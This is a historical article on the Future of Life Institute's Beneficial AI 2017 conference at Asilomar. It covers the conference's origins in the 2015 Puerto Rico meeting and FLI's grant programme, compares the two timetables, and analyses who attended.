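# The Beneficial AI 2017 Conference at Asilomar: Participants, Program and Format

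## What the conference was and what led to it

Beneficial AI 2017 was an invitation-only meeting about the future of artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit based in Boston, ran it in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, on the California coast. It began with a grantee workshop on 4 and 5 January, where researchers who held FLI grants presented their work to one another. The main conference brought together a larger and more varied group from the evening of 5 January until lunch on 8 January. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, describes the guests as AI researchers from universities and industry, together with people from economics, law, ethics and philosophy. Conn was one of the local organisers, and Conn's page is the main source for the programme.

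The main conference covered economics, human-level AI, superintelligence, and law, policy and ethics, in that order. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), matches people across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence far exceeds people in nearly all such tasks. Most of the working time went to plenary sessions, which were usually three hours of talks and panels for everyone present. After lunch on two days, participants split into small discussion groups for breakout sessions.

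The scientific organising committee had seven members: the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the physicist Max Tegmark, both of MIT, and the computer scientists Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Peter Norvig (Google), Francesca Rossi (Padova and IBM), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) and Bart Selman (Cornell). Tegmark was also FLI's president. The sponsors were Elon Musk, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker.

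The conference's best-known result is the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements on AI research, ethics and long-term issues. According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a draft list and surveyed the attendees before the conference. At Asilomar, breakout groups criticised the revised list, sometimes producing several versions of one principle, and a final survey measured support for each version. Each principle on the final list had the support of at least 90% of the participants. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (CSER), whose researchers and advisers took part, later reported more than 1,500 signatories.

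In the same post, FLI says the purpose of the conference was to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision for AI. That purpose fits the outcome so well that it may owe something to hindsight, since someone at FLI has probably rewritten the post. It is dated 18 January 2017 but says the principles have "since become" influential, which nobody could have written ten days after the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) also quotes sentences from a then-recent post on how the principles came about, and the current text does not contain them. Conn describes a looser aim, which was to discuss the opportunities and challenges of AI and the steps that would make it beneficial.

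### FLI and the Puerto Rico conference

Conn calls the 2017 meeting a sequel to an earlier one. Tallinn and others founded FLI in 2014. Its stated mission was to support research and initiatives for "safeguarding life" and to develop hopeful visions of the future, and it covered nuclear weapons as well as AI. In 2015 FLI was still run entirely by volunteers.

The Future of Life Institute's first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with 79 participants and no press. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) states the goal as identifying research directions that could help to maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. This aim was narrower and more practical than finding a shared vision. All seven members of the 2017 committee had served on the eleven-member Puerto Rico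 committee. The four who did not continue were Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), though the founders all spoke at Asilomar.

Two documents went with the Puerto Rico conference. One was an open letter arguing, as FLI summarised it soon afterwards, that AI research had concentrated on making AI effective, and that its success now made it timely to study how to make AI systems robust and beneficial too. The other was a research priorities document that gave concrete examples of such work, from formal methods and computer security to law and economics. The letter's early signatories included research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft as well as DeepMind's founders. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) counts 8,600 signatures by the end of 2015.

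Musk had spoken in San Juan, and on 15 January 2015 FLI announced that he would give it $10 million for a worldwide research programme. CSER (2015), which had given the conference organisational support, presented the gift as following from his attendance. Musk gave a compatible explanation, pointing to the letter. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, which Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reprinted, and he added that he agreed with them.

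Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* records that FLI planned to hold its second AI safety conference in 2016, at an estimated cost of at least $150,000. By the time the conference took place in 2017, the researchers funded by Musk's donation had results to show.

### The grant programme

The Future of Life Institute opened its call for proposals on 22 January 2015, one week after announcing the donation. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million in a first wave of grants. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 would support small teams for up to three years, and centre grants of $500,000 to $1.5 million would set up research centres on AI policy. The main condition was that the research should make AI more robust or more beneficial, not just more capable.

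The call was broad within that limit. Its computer science topics included verification (proving that a system has certain formal properties) and validity (ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements doesn't still behave in unwanted ways). It also invited work on liability law, autonomous weapons and the labour market, and proposals for summer schools. FLI expected to spend about half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, and to split the rest equally between education and a combined category of law, ethics and economics.

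Kumar (2016), in *Grants Timeline*, lists the 2015 dates for FLI's grants: 1 March for first proposals, 17 May for full proposals from invited applicants, 1 July for the announcement of the winners and 1 September for the start of funding. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants.

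FLI has published different figures for how much the teams received. It put the total at about $7 million in its July 2015 announcement and $7.1 million in its annual report for that year, against requests for $105 million. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, lists $6.5 million for the same 37 recipients. The higher figures roughly match the $6 million from Musk plus $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, which added its grant because it judged that good proposals would go unfunded at the planned level. FLI does not explain the lower figure, but the sums it announced in July were recommendations still subject to due diligence, so some of the money may never have been paid out. FLI's website also gives a figure of $11 million, in the title of *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That matches Musk's whole pledge plus the Open Philanthropy grant, but FLI was holding back $4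 million of the pledge for later rounds.

Open Philanthropy's contribution also made shorter projects possible. Musk's money had to be distributed in equal parts over three years, $2 million a year, so any project that lasted only one or two years would have left some of it unspent. In an April 2017 review, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding line before it contributed.

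The largest single award, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom for a policy research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would share. Most awards were far smaller. Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would have expected one graduate student to cost. Several awards funded research on value learning, which is how a machine can infer what people want instead of following a fixed goal. Russell led one of these projects. Owain Evans at Oxford led another, which tried to infer people's preferences from their choices while accounting for poor planning and procrastination.

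Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round overall, but its criticisms bear on who later came to Asilomar. FLI had told finalists that proposals below $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought that small budgets and long application forms may have deterred some strong applicants from leading institutions, and that this may partly explain why deep learning (the training of large neural networks, by then a leading approach in AI) was under-represented among the winners. By 2017 it also worried that some applicants in any such competition will relabel work they would have done anyway. The grantees were therefore probably not representative of AI research at the time.

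By January 2017 the multi-year grants had been running for sixteen months and were due to continue until August 2018. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017) reports that the grantees produced over 40 academic publications and that the grants paid for 15 workshops. Open Philanthropy's review gives the number of peer-reviewed papers as 43, but that figure came from FLI, so it is not an independent check. Conn describes the two days at Asilomar as a chance for the grantees to present and discuss their progress.

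### Why Asilomar

Scientists had met at Asilomar before to discuss the risks of their own research. In February 1975, about 150 molecular biologists attended the International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules there. Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources, for example by inserting a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. According to the slides in NIH's *Session I Keynote Baltimore* (2022), the first experiments excited biologists, but some of them then began to imagine self-propagating plasmids that carried toxins, antibiotic resistance or genes that cause cancer. Researchers voluntarily suspended some of the work. At Asilomar they agreed on how to resume it, with a few lawyers and journalists present, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. The meeting has since been the standard example of scientists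 taking responsibility for a risky technology.

AI researchers had met at Asilomar before. In 2008 Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, which he and Selman co-chaired. It had three groups, covering near-term problems, long-term outcomes, and ethics and law. After some months of email and telephone calls, the panel met in person at Asilomar. AAAI gives the dates as 21–22 February 2009 and names nineteen people in the group photograph. Seven of them returned for FLI's meeting eight years later: Margaret Boden, Thomas Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng, Selman, Manuela Veloso and Michael Wellman. Horvitz was on FLI's committee but apparently did not attend, as he is not on Conn's list of those present.

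Horvitz and Selman (2009), the panel's co-chairs, write in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that they picked Asilomar mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but also for its symbolic link to the 1975 meeting. They wanted a report as crisp and readable as the one from 1975, but thought the parallel ended there. The biologists had faced an urgent problem in the middle of a moratorium, while AI researchers found their own field's progress a little disappointing. The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, in which computers might design ever more intelligent computers in a runaway process, and about any large-scale loss of control, but it wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces that long-running study back to the panel.

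By the time of the Puerto Rico conference, Selman's view had changed. In his slides there, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the 2009 meeting had been modelled on the 1975 one and had found no great urgency. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, chiefly because machines were at last beginning to see and hear. He still doubted that the biologists' solution would work for AI. Their experiments had posed immediate dangers, which physical containment largely addressed. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but the underlying techniques, such as face recognition, already existed or had ordinary uses. He thought an agreement to build safeguards into AI systems was more promising.

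So at least one of FLI's organisers had both precedents in mind two years before the 2017 meeting. Others in the same circle also knew about the 1975 conference. Katja Grace, who spoke at the grantee workshop, wrote a detailed study of it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety. Yet FLI names Puerto Rico as the predecessor of its 2017 meeting and did not present the meeting as a successor to either precedent. Its conference page, its newsletter and the current version of its post on the principles don't mention 1975, and the AAAI panel appears only on the conference page, in a line in the descriptions of Horvitz and Selman. Someone may well have made the comparison aloud at Asilomar, and the title "Asilomar AI Principles" suggests it, but in print the link between 1975 and 2017 comes mostly from later writers. Inf'OGM, for instance, mentions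 FLI's conference in an article on the biologists' fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025.

### What survives

Most of the surviving evidence comes from FLI: the timetables of both meetings, booklets of participants' biographies, captioned group photographs, slides and video recordings. The timetables show what the organisers planned, which is not always what happened, and the captions are incomplete, with one person in the 2017 photograph marked only by a question mark. Slides and videos exist only for speakers who agreed to release them. The 2015 meeting used the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but not attribute it, and FLI's version also barred sharing statements without permission. The 2017 participants had a "FrieNDA", an informal promise of confidentiality named by combining "friend" with "NDA" (non-disclosure agreement). The main record of conversations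 outside the plenary sessions is the recollections that a few participants wrote down.

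## The timetable, compared with that of Puerto Rico

Conn gives start and end times for every session at Asilomar, and the Future of Life Institute did the same for Puerto Rico. The 2017 meeting ran for six days, from Tuesday 3 January to Sunday 8 January, counting the evening when the grant recipients arrived. Conn calls it "five days dedicated to beneficial AI".

### The six days at Asilomar

The grant recipients registered on Tuesday afternoon and signed up for breakout sessions at a reception that evening. Their workshop ran from nine in the morning until six on Wednesday and Thursday. Wednesday's talks covered value learning in the morning, then verification and AI systems that modify themselves. Thursday's talks covered controlling AI systems and managing uncertainty, then governance, ethics, education and prediction. Both days had breakout sessions in the early afternoon, and Wednesday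 also had an hour of lightning talks (very short presentations in quick succession).

Guests for the main conference could register on Thursday afternoon, while the workshop was still running. The workshop ended at six, when the main conference's welcome reception began, so the two groups could meet.

Tegmark opened the main conference on Friday morning. The morning session, "Progress since Puerto Rico 2015", included the group photograph and five talks, by Brynjolfsson, Russell, the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, Viktoriya Krakovna of DeepMind and FLI, and the law scholar Ryan Calo. Two hours of breakout sessions followed lunch, and the economics session took up the rest of the afternoon. Saturday had the same structure, with human-level AI in the morning and superintelligence in the afternoon, and ended with a four-hour banquet. Sunday morning was devoted to law, policy and ethics,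 and the participants left after lunch.

### The two main programmes

The main conference closely followed the outline of the Puerto Rico conference. Both began with an evening reception, continued for two full days and finished at lunchtime the day after. The table shows the number of talks and panels in each session. The 2017 economics session includes two talks that are missing from Conn's page, as the next part discusses.

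| | Puerto Rico, 2015 | Asilomar, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | Saturday, 9:00–12:00: 4 talks | Friday, 9:00–12:00: 5 talks |
| Economics | Saturday, 16:00–19:00: 3 talks, 1 panel | Friday, 15:00–18:00: 3 talks, 2 panels, 1 fireside chat |
| Human-level AI | Sunday, 9:00–12:00: 3 talks, 1 panel | Saturday, 9:00–12:00: 3 talks, 1 panel |
| Superintelligence | Sunday, 16:00–19:00: 4 talks, 1 panel | Saturday, 15:00–18:00: 3 talks, 2 panels |
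| Law and ethics | Monday, 9:00–12:00: 3 talks, 1 panel | Sunday, 9:00–12:00: 2 talks, 3 panels |
| Breakout sessions | 2 sessions of 2 h 15 min, each with a 15-minute slot for reports | 2 sessions of 2 h |
| Total plenary time | 15 hours: 17 talks, 4 panels | 15 hours: 16 talks, 8 panels, 1 fireside chat |

Each theme had three hours in both years. The overview sessions were also similar. In 2015 there was one review talk on each of the other four themes, and three of the four speakers (Brynjolfsson, Calo and Russell) spoke again in the 2017 opening session.

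Breakout time fell from four and a half hours in Puerto Rico to four at Asilomar. The 2015 timetable lists its breakout periods as "free play/breakout sessions on the beach", so some of that time was probably leisure. Puerto Rico had a half-hour coffee break after each breakout session and then fifteen minutes for the groups to report to everyone else. The 2017 timetable has neither, and its afternoon plenary session starts as soon as the breakout sessions end. Including the reports, Puerto Rico had twenty working hours and the main conference at Asilomar had nineteen.

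The number of panels doubled, which changed the format of sessions. The Future of Life Institute described a typical three-hour session in 2015 as a few 20-minute talks followed by a panel discussion, which opened with brief remarks from panellists who had not given a talk. Three talks took an hour, leaving up to two hours for the discussion. Conn doesn't give the length of individual talks in 2017. If they again took 20 minutes, the three panels on Sunday morning had about 47 minutes each. The policy panel had seven members, so each had less than seven minutes on average, even without questions from the audience. Only the human-level AI session kept the old format, with three talks and one panel. On the same assumption, its eight panellists had about fifteen minutes each.

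As a result, more people appeared on stage. The eight panels had 49 places, filled by 48 people because Hassabis sat on two. Tegmark, Brynjolfsson and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman appeared without joining a panel, bringing the total for the main programme to 51. The 2015 timetable names 29 people, although its lists of panellists may be incomplete.

The organisers also rewrote the questions for each session. For the economics session in 2015, they asked how to gain the economic benefits of AI while limiting unwanted effects on the labour market. In 2017 they asked how automation could increase prosperity without leaving people short of "income or purpose". The 2015 session "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" was about what would happen if one occurred. In 2017 they replaced "Intelligence explosion" with "Superintelligence" in the title and asked what would follow from human-level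 AI. The new wording made it easier to take part without accepting that an intelligence explosion would happen.

The other two sessions added more practical questions in 2017. In 2015 the organisers had suggested whole brain emulation (copying a human brain in software) as one possible route to human-level AI. In 2017 they dropped this and asked instead how to stop future systems from crashing, malfunctioning or getting hacked. The 2015 law session had dealt with autonomous systems, especially who is liable when they cause harm. The 2017 session also covered international treaties and the fairness of algorithms.

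### The missing economics talks

Conn's timetable for Friday's economics session has the heading "Talks" between the two panels, but lists no names under it. Copies of Conn's page from two different dates have the same gap.

Other sources supply two missing names. One is Jeffrey Sachs, an economist at Columbia University. The title slide of his talk, *Robotics, AI, and the Macro-Economy* (Sachs, 2017), gives the name and place of the conference, and he has posted the talk on his website.

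The other is almost certainly Andrew McAfee, an economist at MIT who co-directed its Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE). *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (MIT IDE, 2017) summarises a presentation he gave at the conference and links to a recording. *Singularity Attacks!* (Metz, 2017), a blog's copy of a Wired article, reports that he spoke on the first day, which is consistent with Friday. Sachs and McAfee were also both on the panel directly after the empty heading.

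There may have been a third speaker, and the order of the talks is unknown. The third speaker was probably not Brynjolfsson, because Conn lists his talk, with slides and a recording, on Friday morning. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter describes his talk in almost the same words as the question for the economics session, but the wording was probably just borrowed.

### What was new in 2017

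The workshop was the largest addition. Puerto Rico had no equivalent because FLI had no grant recipients yet. The workshop's four plenary sessions lasted twelve hours, three fewer than those of the main conference, and included 26 talks by grant winners and eight panels. Each talk or panel had an average of about 21 minutes, compared with 36 in the main conference and 43 in Puerto Rico. There were also seven lightning talks of less than nine minutes each and three one-hour breakout sessions.

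Technical research took up nine of the workshop's twelve plenary hours. In the main conference, economics and law had as much time as human-level AI and superintelligence. A grant recipient who stayed for all six days therefore attended a much more technical meeting than someone who arrived on Thursday evening.

Each of the three technical sessions, held before most of the guests had arrived, ended with two panels. In the first, the speakers discussed future directions for their own area of research. The second took up a broader question, and some of these were among the most speculative of the week. Wednesday morning's panel discussed whether people will ever build human-level AI, and the afternoon's discussed how fast an AI system might become more capable by repeatedly improving itself. On Thursday a "red team", a group whose job is to find the faults in a plan, discussed what could go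 wrong with AGI and how to avoid it.

The main conference had new formats too. The economics session closed with a fireside chat, an informal conversation on stage, in which Kahneman discussed what makes people happy. This followed from the session's new question about purpose. On Saturday a second panel discussed what researchers could do now to improve the chances of a good outcome. In Puerto Rico that question had been on the programme but had no panel of its own. On Sunday the organisers split what had been one panel on law and ethics into three, on policy and governance, law, and ethics. This made room for 17 panellists and let the lawyers discuss law among themselves, but it left less time for people from the three fields to question one another.

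Unlike in Puerto Rico, the breakout sessions were also used to work on the draft principles. The timetable doesn't give topics for these sessions, so it is unclear how much of the four hours went to the principles. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), by a blogger who took part, describes discussing them at tables in a "lunch session". The timetable has ordinary lunches from twelve to one, with breakout sessions straight afterwards, so either the discussion started over lunch or the blogger was referring loosely to the early afternoon. The timetable also has no slot for the final survey that the Future of Life Institute describes.

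### Rules on publicity

FLI set strict rules in Puerto Rico to encourage candid discussion. Many speakers later gave permission to share their talks. FLI's *AI conference* (2015) notes that most of them had posted their talks, and the full programme links to slides for all but four of the 17: Calo, Hassabis, Musk and the Georgetown law professor David Vladeck. The programme has no recordings, so the four panel discussions are missing from the public record.

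Conn mentions the "FrieNDA" of 2017 without defining it. According to Mythos One, a personal website with no connection to the conference, anyone who wants to share something covered by a FrieNDA asks first. FLI also asked before sharing slides and videos, so the rule for talks was much the same as in 2015.

The important difference from Puerto Rico was that FLI filmed the main conference and published most of the film. On a page dated four days after the meeting ended, Conn already expected to include "almost everything". By early February FLI was promoting the first five videos in its newsletter, and on 21 February Conn (2017) set up a separate page for the recordings, *BAI Videos*. Conn's timetable now links to videos of Tegmark's welcome, the fireside chat, all eight panels and 12 of the 14 talks it lists. The two missing talks are by Legg and by Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous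 weapons who was then at Oxford.

The workshop had less publicity. FLI posted slides for 22 of the 26 grant-winner talks, but Conn links to no videos from those two days. The workshop's eight panels are therefore as poorly documented as the panels in Puerto Rico. The breakout sessions in both years are also poorly documented.

According to Slate Star Codex, the conference policy also discouraged participants from giving detailed accounts of who said what, so that people would not worry about how others might report their words. The blog post therefore describes most speakers without naming them. Some could still be identified, or at least guessed at, because FLI had published the list of participants. When the blogger praised an unnamed "Harvard philosophy professor" who moderated a discussion of the principles, a reader found no such professor on the list and suggested Joshua Greene, who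 works at Harvard in another field.

Metz calls the meeting a "private conference" and seems to have relied on the videos and on interviews with people who had been there, including McAfee. McAfee told him that several of the field's "rock stars" had come up to him after his talk and said he was underestimating the speed of change. Metz doesn't name them, perhaps because McAfee didn't. The policy allowed participants to pass on this kind of remark, which is impossible to check.

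The recordings make the plenary sessions of 2017 far better documented than those of 2015. If the panellists knew they were being filmed, some were probably more guarded on stage than over lunch. Speakers could refuse to release a talk, but a panellist who wanted to withhold one awkward answer would have had to ask FLI to cut or drop a discussion that included several other people.

### Organisers and sponsors

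FLI's scientific organising committee shrank from eleven members for Puerto Rico in 2015 to seven in 2017, and FLI does not explain why. The balance between universities and companies barely changed, with five of the eleven working for companies in 2015 and three of the seven in 2017. One of those three was Rossi, who had added a post at IBM to her professorship in Padova since 2015. The number of members from Google fell from four to one, because those who left included the three founders of DeepMind, which Google owned.

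DeepMind was at least as visible at the Asilomar conference itself as it had been in Puerto Rico. In Puerto Rico, Hassabis gave a talk and Legg sat on a panel. At Asilomar, Hassabis gave a talk and joined two panels, Legg gave a talk and joined one, and Suleyman was on the first economics panel. Krakovna, who worked for both DeepMind and FLI, also gave a talk and sat on a panel.

Brynjolfsson and Tegmark were the only members of either committee from outside AI research. Neither committee had a specialist in law, philosophy or ethics, although these subjects had their own session in both years. All the committee members who planned the 2017 programme also appeared in it, except Horvitz.

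The local organisers, mostly from FLI, changed even less. Six of the seven from Puerto Rico returned: Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark, Krakovna, Janos Kramar, Richard Mallah and Tegmark. Conn, Tucker Davey and Lucas Perry joined them, for a total of nine.

The list of sponsors changed much more. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided the funding and organisational support for Puerto Rico. The three were closely connected, as Conn's timetable lists Tallinn under both organisations. By 2017 he was the only one of them still on the list, and the other four sponsors were new. Two of the new sponsors, Musk and Open Philanthropy, had also paid for the research grants, so they supported both the research presented at the workshop and the event itself.

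Neither page lists how much each sponsor gave. Some sponsors took part in the meeting, and Musk and Tallinn were both on the superintelligence panel. The comparison with 2015 is evidence that the new donors did not influence the choice of subjects. The Puerto Rico conference already had the same five sessions, in the same order and with three hours for each, before Musk had promised FLI any money and before Open Philanthropy had contributed to the grants. The donors could still have influenced the choice of speakers.

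### What the timetables leave out

Both timetables are partly plans and partly records. Conn posted the 2017 one after the meeting, so it could have been corrected, and many of its entries link to a video that proves the session took place. The full page on Puerto Rico is dated nine months after that conference but still reads like an announcement, with phrases such as "panelists include". Neither page mentions anyone dropping out or any session overrunning.

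Other sources confirm some of the entries. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford reported that Owain Evans and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave talks on the subjects of their research, and both are in the workshop timetable. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018), a New York Times article, puts Musk on a nine-person panel about superintelligence on the second day, which matches Conn's list for Saturday afternoon.

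The same article gives an example of what a timetable leaves out. Each panellist had to say whether superintelligence was possible. Everyone answered yes until the microphone reached Musk, who said no, and the audience laughed because they knew he believed the opposite. Someone who had only a written list of the answers would have thought he was the panel's one sceptic.

It is also hard to tell from the timetables who spoke most. Selman and Andrew Critch, a researcher at MIRI and Berkeley, have the most entries over the six days, with five each, counting a panel that Critch moderated. All but one of these ten entries were at the workshop, and a panelist could have spoken for two minutes or twenty. Moderators can steer a discussion, but Conn names them for only two panels, both at the workshop. According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, Tegmark moderated the panel with Musk.

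The timetables also don't show who attended each session. The group photograph is from Friday morning's session, and Conn lists sixteen participants who are not in it. Seven of them, including Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, were on panels later in the conference, so some may have come for only part of it. Conn's lists are also incomplete. Hassabis is missing from both the caption and the list of people not in the photograph, although there is a video of his talk. Horvitz is also missing from both, but he may still have been at Asilomar.

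## The participants, compared with those of Puerto Rico

The Future of Life Institute prepared a booklet of short biographies for each conference. *The Future of AI*, the booklet for Puerto Rico, has 77 entries, and *Participants & Attendees*, the one for Asilomar, has 149. The guest list almost doubled in two years, but the balance between professions stayed much the same. The clearest change was the arrival of campaigners and think tanks, which had been almost absent in 2015.

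### How many people came

The 2017 booklet lists expected guests, so an entry doesn't prove that someone attended. FLI must have compiled it before the meeting, because two entries describe events in January 2017 as still to come. According to his entry, Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote about AI safety, "will be a researcher at OpenAI" from that month. ShaoLan Hsueh, who created a method for learning Chinese, was due to launch a podcast on 1 January.

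Someone without a biography may still have attended. Conn names 140 people in the group photograph, marks one other with a question mark, and lists 16 more as "not in photo". Of the 156 people named, nine have no biography. Two of the nine were AI researchers: Percy Liang of Stanford, who gave a talk at the workshop, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. Sonia Sachs and Noah Rothberg share surnames with guests who do have biographies, and may have come with them. The other five are David Marble, Paul Merolla, Jeff Mohr, Philip Sabes and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google.

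Page is the most prominent of the nine, and his attendance is the hardest to confirm. Conn's heading "not in photo" implies that he was at Asilomar at some point. The Future of Life Institute's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) also lists him among the industry leaders who attended, but FLI may have copied his name from Conn's list. He doesn't appear in the timetable. The simplest explanation is that he accepted late, or came for only part of the conference, and that FLI never added him to the booklet.

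The booklet includes Hassabis and one other person missing from Conn's lists, Rao Kambhampati, who was then president of AAAI and sat on a panel that FLI filmed. Adding them brings the number of named people to 158. The booklet has no biography of Horvitz either, which makes it a little more likely that he wasn't at Asilomar.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives a lower figure in its annual report, 146 attendees for the main conference, but doesn't explain how it counted them. Some of the 158 may have attended only the workshop. Fuxin Li of Oregon State University, for example, gave a talk there on Thursday but is not in the photograph from Friday morning. FLI may also have left out companions or people who had cancelled.

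Describing the meeting as having "more than 100" participants is consistent with all of these figures, and would still be accurate if 40 of the people in the booklet had not attended. The figure of 149 is an exact count of the biographies, but not necessarily of the people who attended.

The uncertainty affects how many supporters each Asilomar AI Principle needed to reach the 90% support that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reports. The number is 132 if FLI means 90% of 146 people, and 143 if it means 90% of everyone named. FLI doesn't say how many people answered the survey.

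The count for Puerto Rico has the same problem on a smaller scale. The usual figure of 79 participants matches the number of names in the Future of Life Institute's caption for the 2015 group photograph. Seven of those people have no biography, including Sam Teller, who worked for Musk, and the author Sam Harris. Another five people have a biography but are not in the photograph, so up to 84 people may have attended.

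### Main affiliations

The table below puts each person in one row, based on the first current post in their biography. Emeritus posts don't count as current. Academics are in the row for their research subject, and people with no stated post are in the row that best fits the work described.

Institutes that study AI safety, the long-term future of AI or existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) have their own row, even if they belong to a university. Bostrom is in that row for both years, although the 2015 booklet lists his chair in philosophy first. The row for companies includes two non-profit laboratories, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose work resembled that of the company laboratories.

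| Main affiliation | 2015 | 2017 | Examples from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or public AI research | 21 | 37 | Yoshua Bengio (Montreal), Daniela Rus (MIT), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) |
| Company or AI laboratory | 20 | 43 | Demis Hassabis (DeepMind), Yann LeCun (Facebook), Andrew Ng (Baidu) |
| AI-safety or existential-risk institute | 12 | 21 | Nick Bostrom (Oxford), Nate Soares (MIRI), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge) |
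| Economics | 4 | 3 | Erik Brynjolfsson, Andrew McAfee, Jeffrey Sachs |
| Law | 2 | 3 | Ryan Calo, Martina Kunz, Matt Scherer |
| Philosophy and ethics | 5 | 9 | David Chalmers, Patrick Lin, Huw Price |
| Other academic subjects | 6 | 10 | Daniel Kahneman (psychology), Allan Dafoe (political science), Max Tegmark (physics) |
| Government and UN | 0 | 2 | Jason Matheny (US intelligence research), Irakli Beridze (UN) |
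| Civil society and think tanks | 1 | 9 | Anthony Romero (civil liberties), Stephen Goose (human rights) |
| Funders and investors | 5 | 8 | Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy), Jaan Tallinn, Alexander Tamas |
| Media and arts | 1 | 4 | Joseph Gordon-Levitt (actor), Sam Harris (author) |
| Total | 77 | 149 | |

University AI researchers and people from companies together made up 53% of the 2015 list and 54% of the 2017 list, with companies narrowly overtaking universities in 2017. The row for companies includes many people who didn't do AI research, such as Google's general counsel, DeepMind's public policy manager and the inventor of a method for sequencing DNA.

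In 2017, 18 guests (12%) worked for Google, its parent company Alphabet or DeepMind, ten of them at DeepMind. In 2015 the same companies had ten guests, or 13%. Their share was therefore steady, but more of their competitors attended in 2017. Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Baidu, IBM and Microsoft all had someone at Asilomar, while nobody in the 2015 booklet had a main post at any of the six.

OpenAI was founded in December 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, and Altman and Musk were among its founders. The January 2017 booklet lists five of its staff: Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Ian Goodfellow, Catherine Olsson and Ilya Sutskever. Christiano was about to join them, and Teller and the investor Shivon Zilis advised the organisation. Including Altman and Musk, ten people at Asilomar had a tie to OpenAI.

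More guests were close to safety and existential-risk institutes than the row for those institutes shows. Tegmark was president of FLI but counts as a physicist, and Krakovna, another co-founder, counts under DeepMind. None of CSER's three founders (Price, Tallinn and the astronomer Martin Rees) is in the row either, though CSER reported that all three gave talks or sat on panels. Including founders, directors, research associates, advisers and regular collaborators raises the figure from 21 to about 38, a quarter of the list.

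Some other placements are debatable too. Altman is in the row for funders because he was president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups. Angela Kane was the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs until 2015, but by 2017 she worked at a think tank in Vienna. James Manyika, who spoke on economics in Puerto Rico, is under companies because he ran the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Moving people like these would change a small row such as economics, but not the overall balance.

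The sources also differ on where a few people worked. Conn's timetable lists the nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler at MIT, while his biography lists him at Oxford. The timetable lists Brian Ziebart at the University of Chicago, but he taught at the separate University of Illinois at Chicago. In 2015 the timetable listed the AI researcher Joscha Bach at MIT, while the booklet describes him as running a business in Berlin. The biographies are more detailed but not always more up to date.

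### Who came back

Forty-six people have a biography in both booklets. Two more, Harris and Teller, appear in the 2015 photograph and have biographies in the 2017 booklet. That makes 48 people known to have attended both meetings, more than half of those who may have been in Puerto Rico.

Most of them belonged to groups that already worked together. They included six of FLI's nine local organisers, the three founders of DeepMind, and researchers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. Norvig and Horvitz helped plan the Puerto Rico conference, but neither appears in its booklet or photograph. The 2017 conference may therefore have been the first FLI conference Norvig attended.

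Several returning participants had changed jobs. Krakovna had finished a doctorate at Harvard and joined DeepMind. Nick Hay, a former student of Russell's, had gone to the AI company Vicarious. Christiano was about to leave university for OpenAI. None of the 46 had moved from a company to a university. Sutskever had moved from Google to OpenAI, and Daniel Dewey had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy, where he funded the kind of research he had done before.

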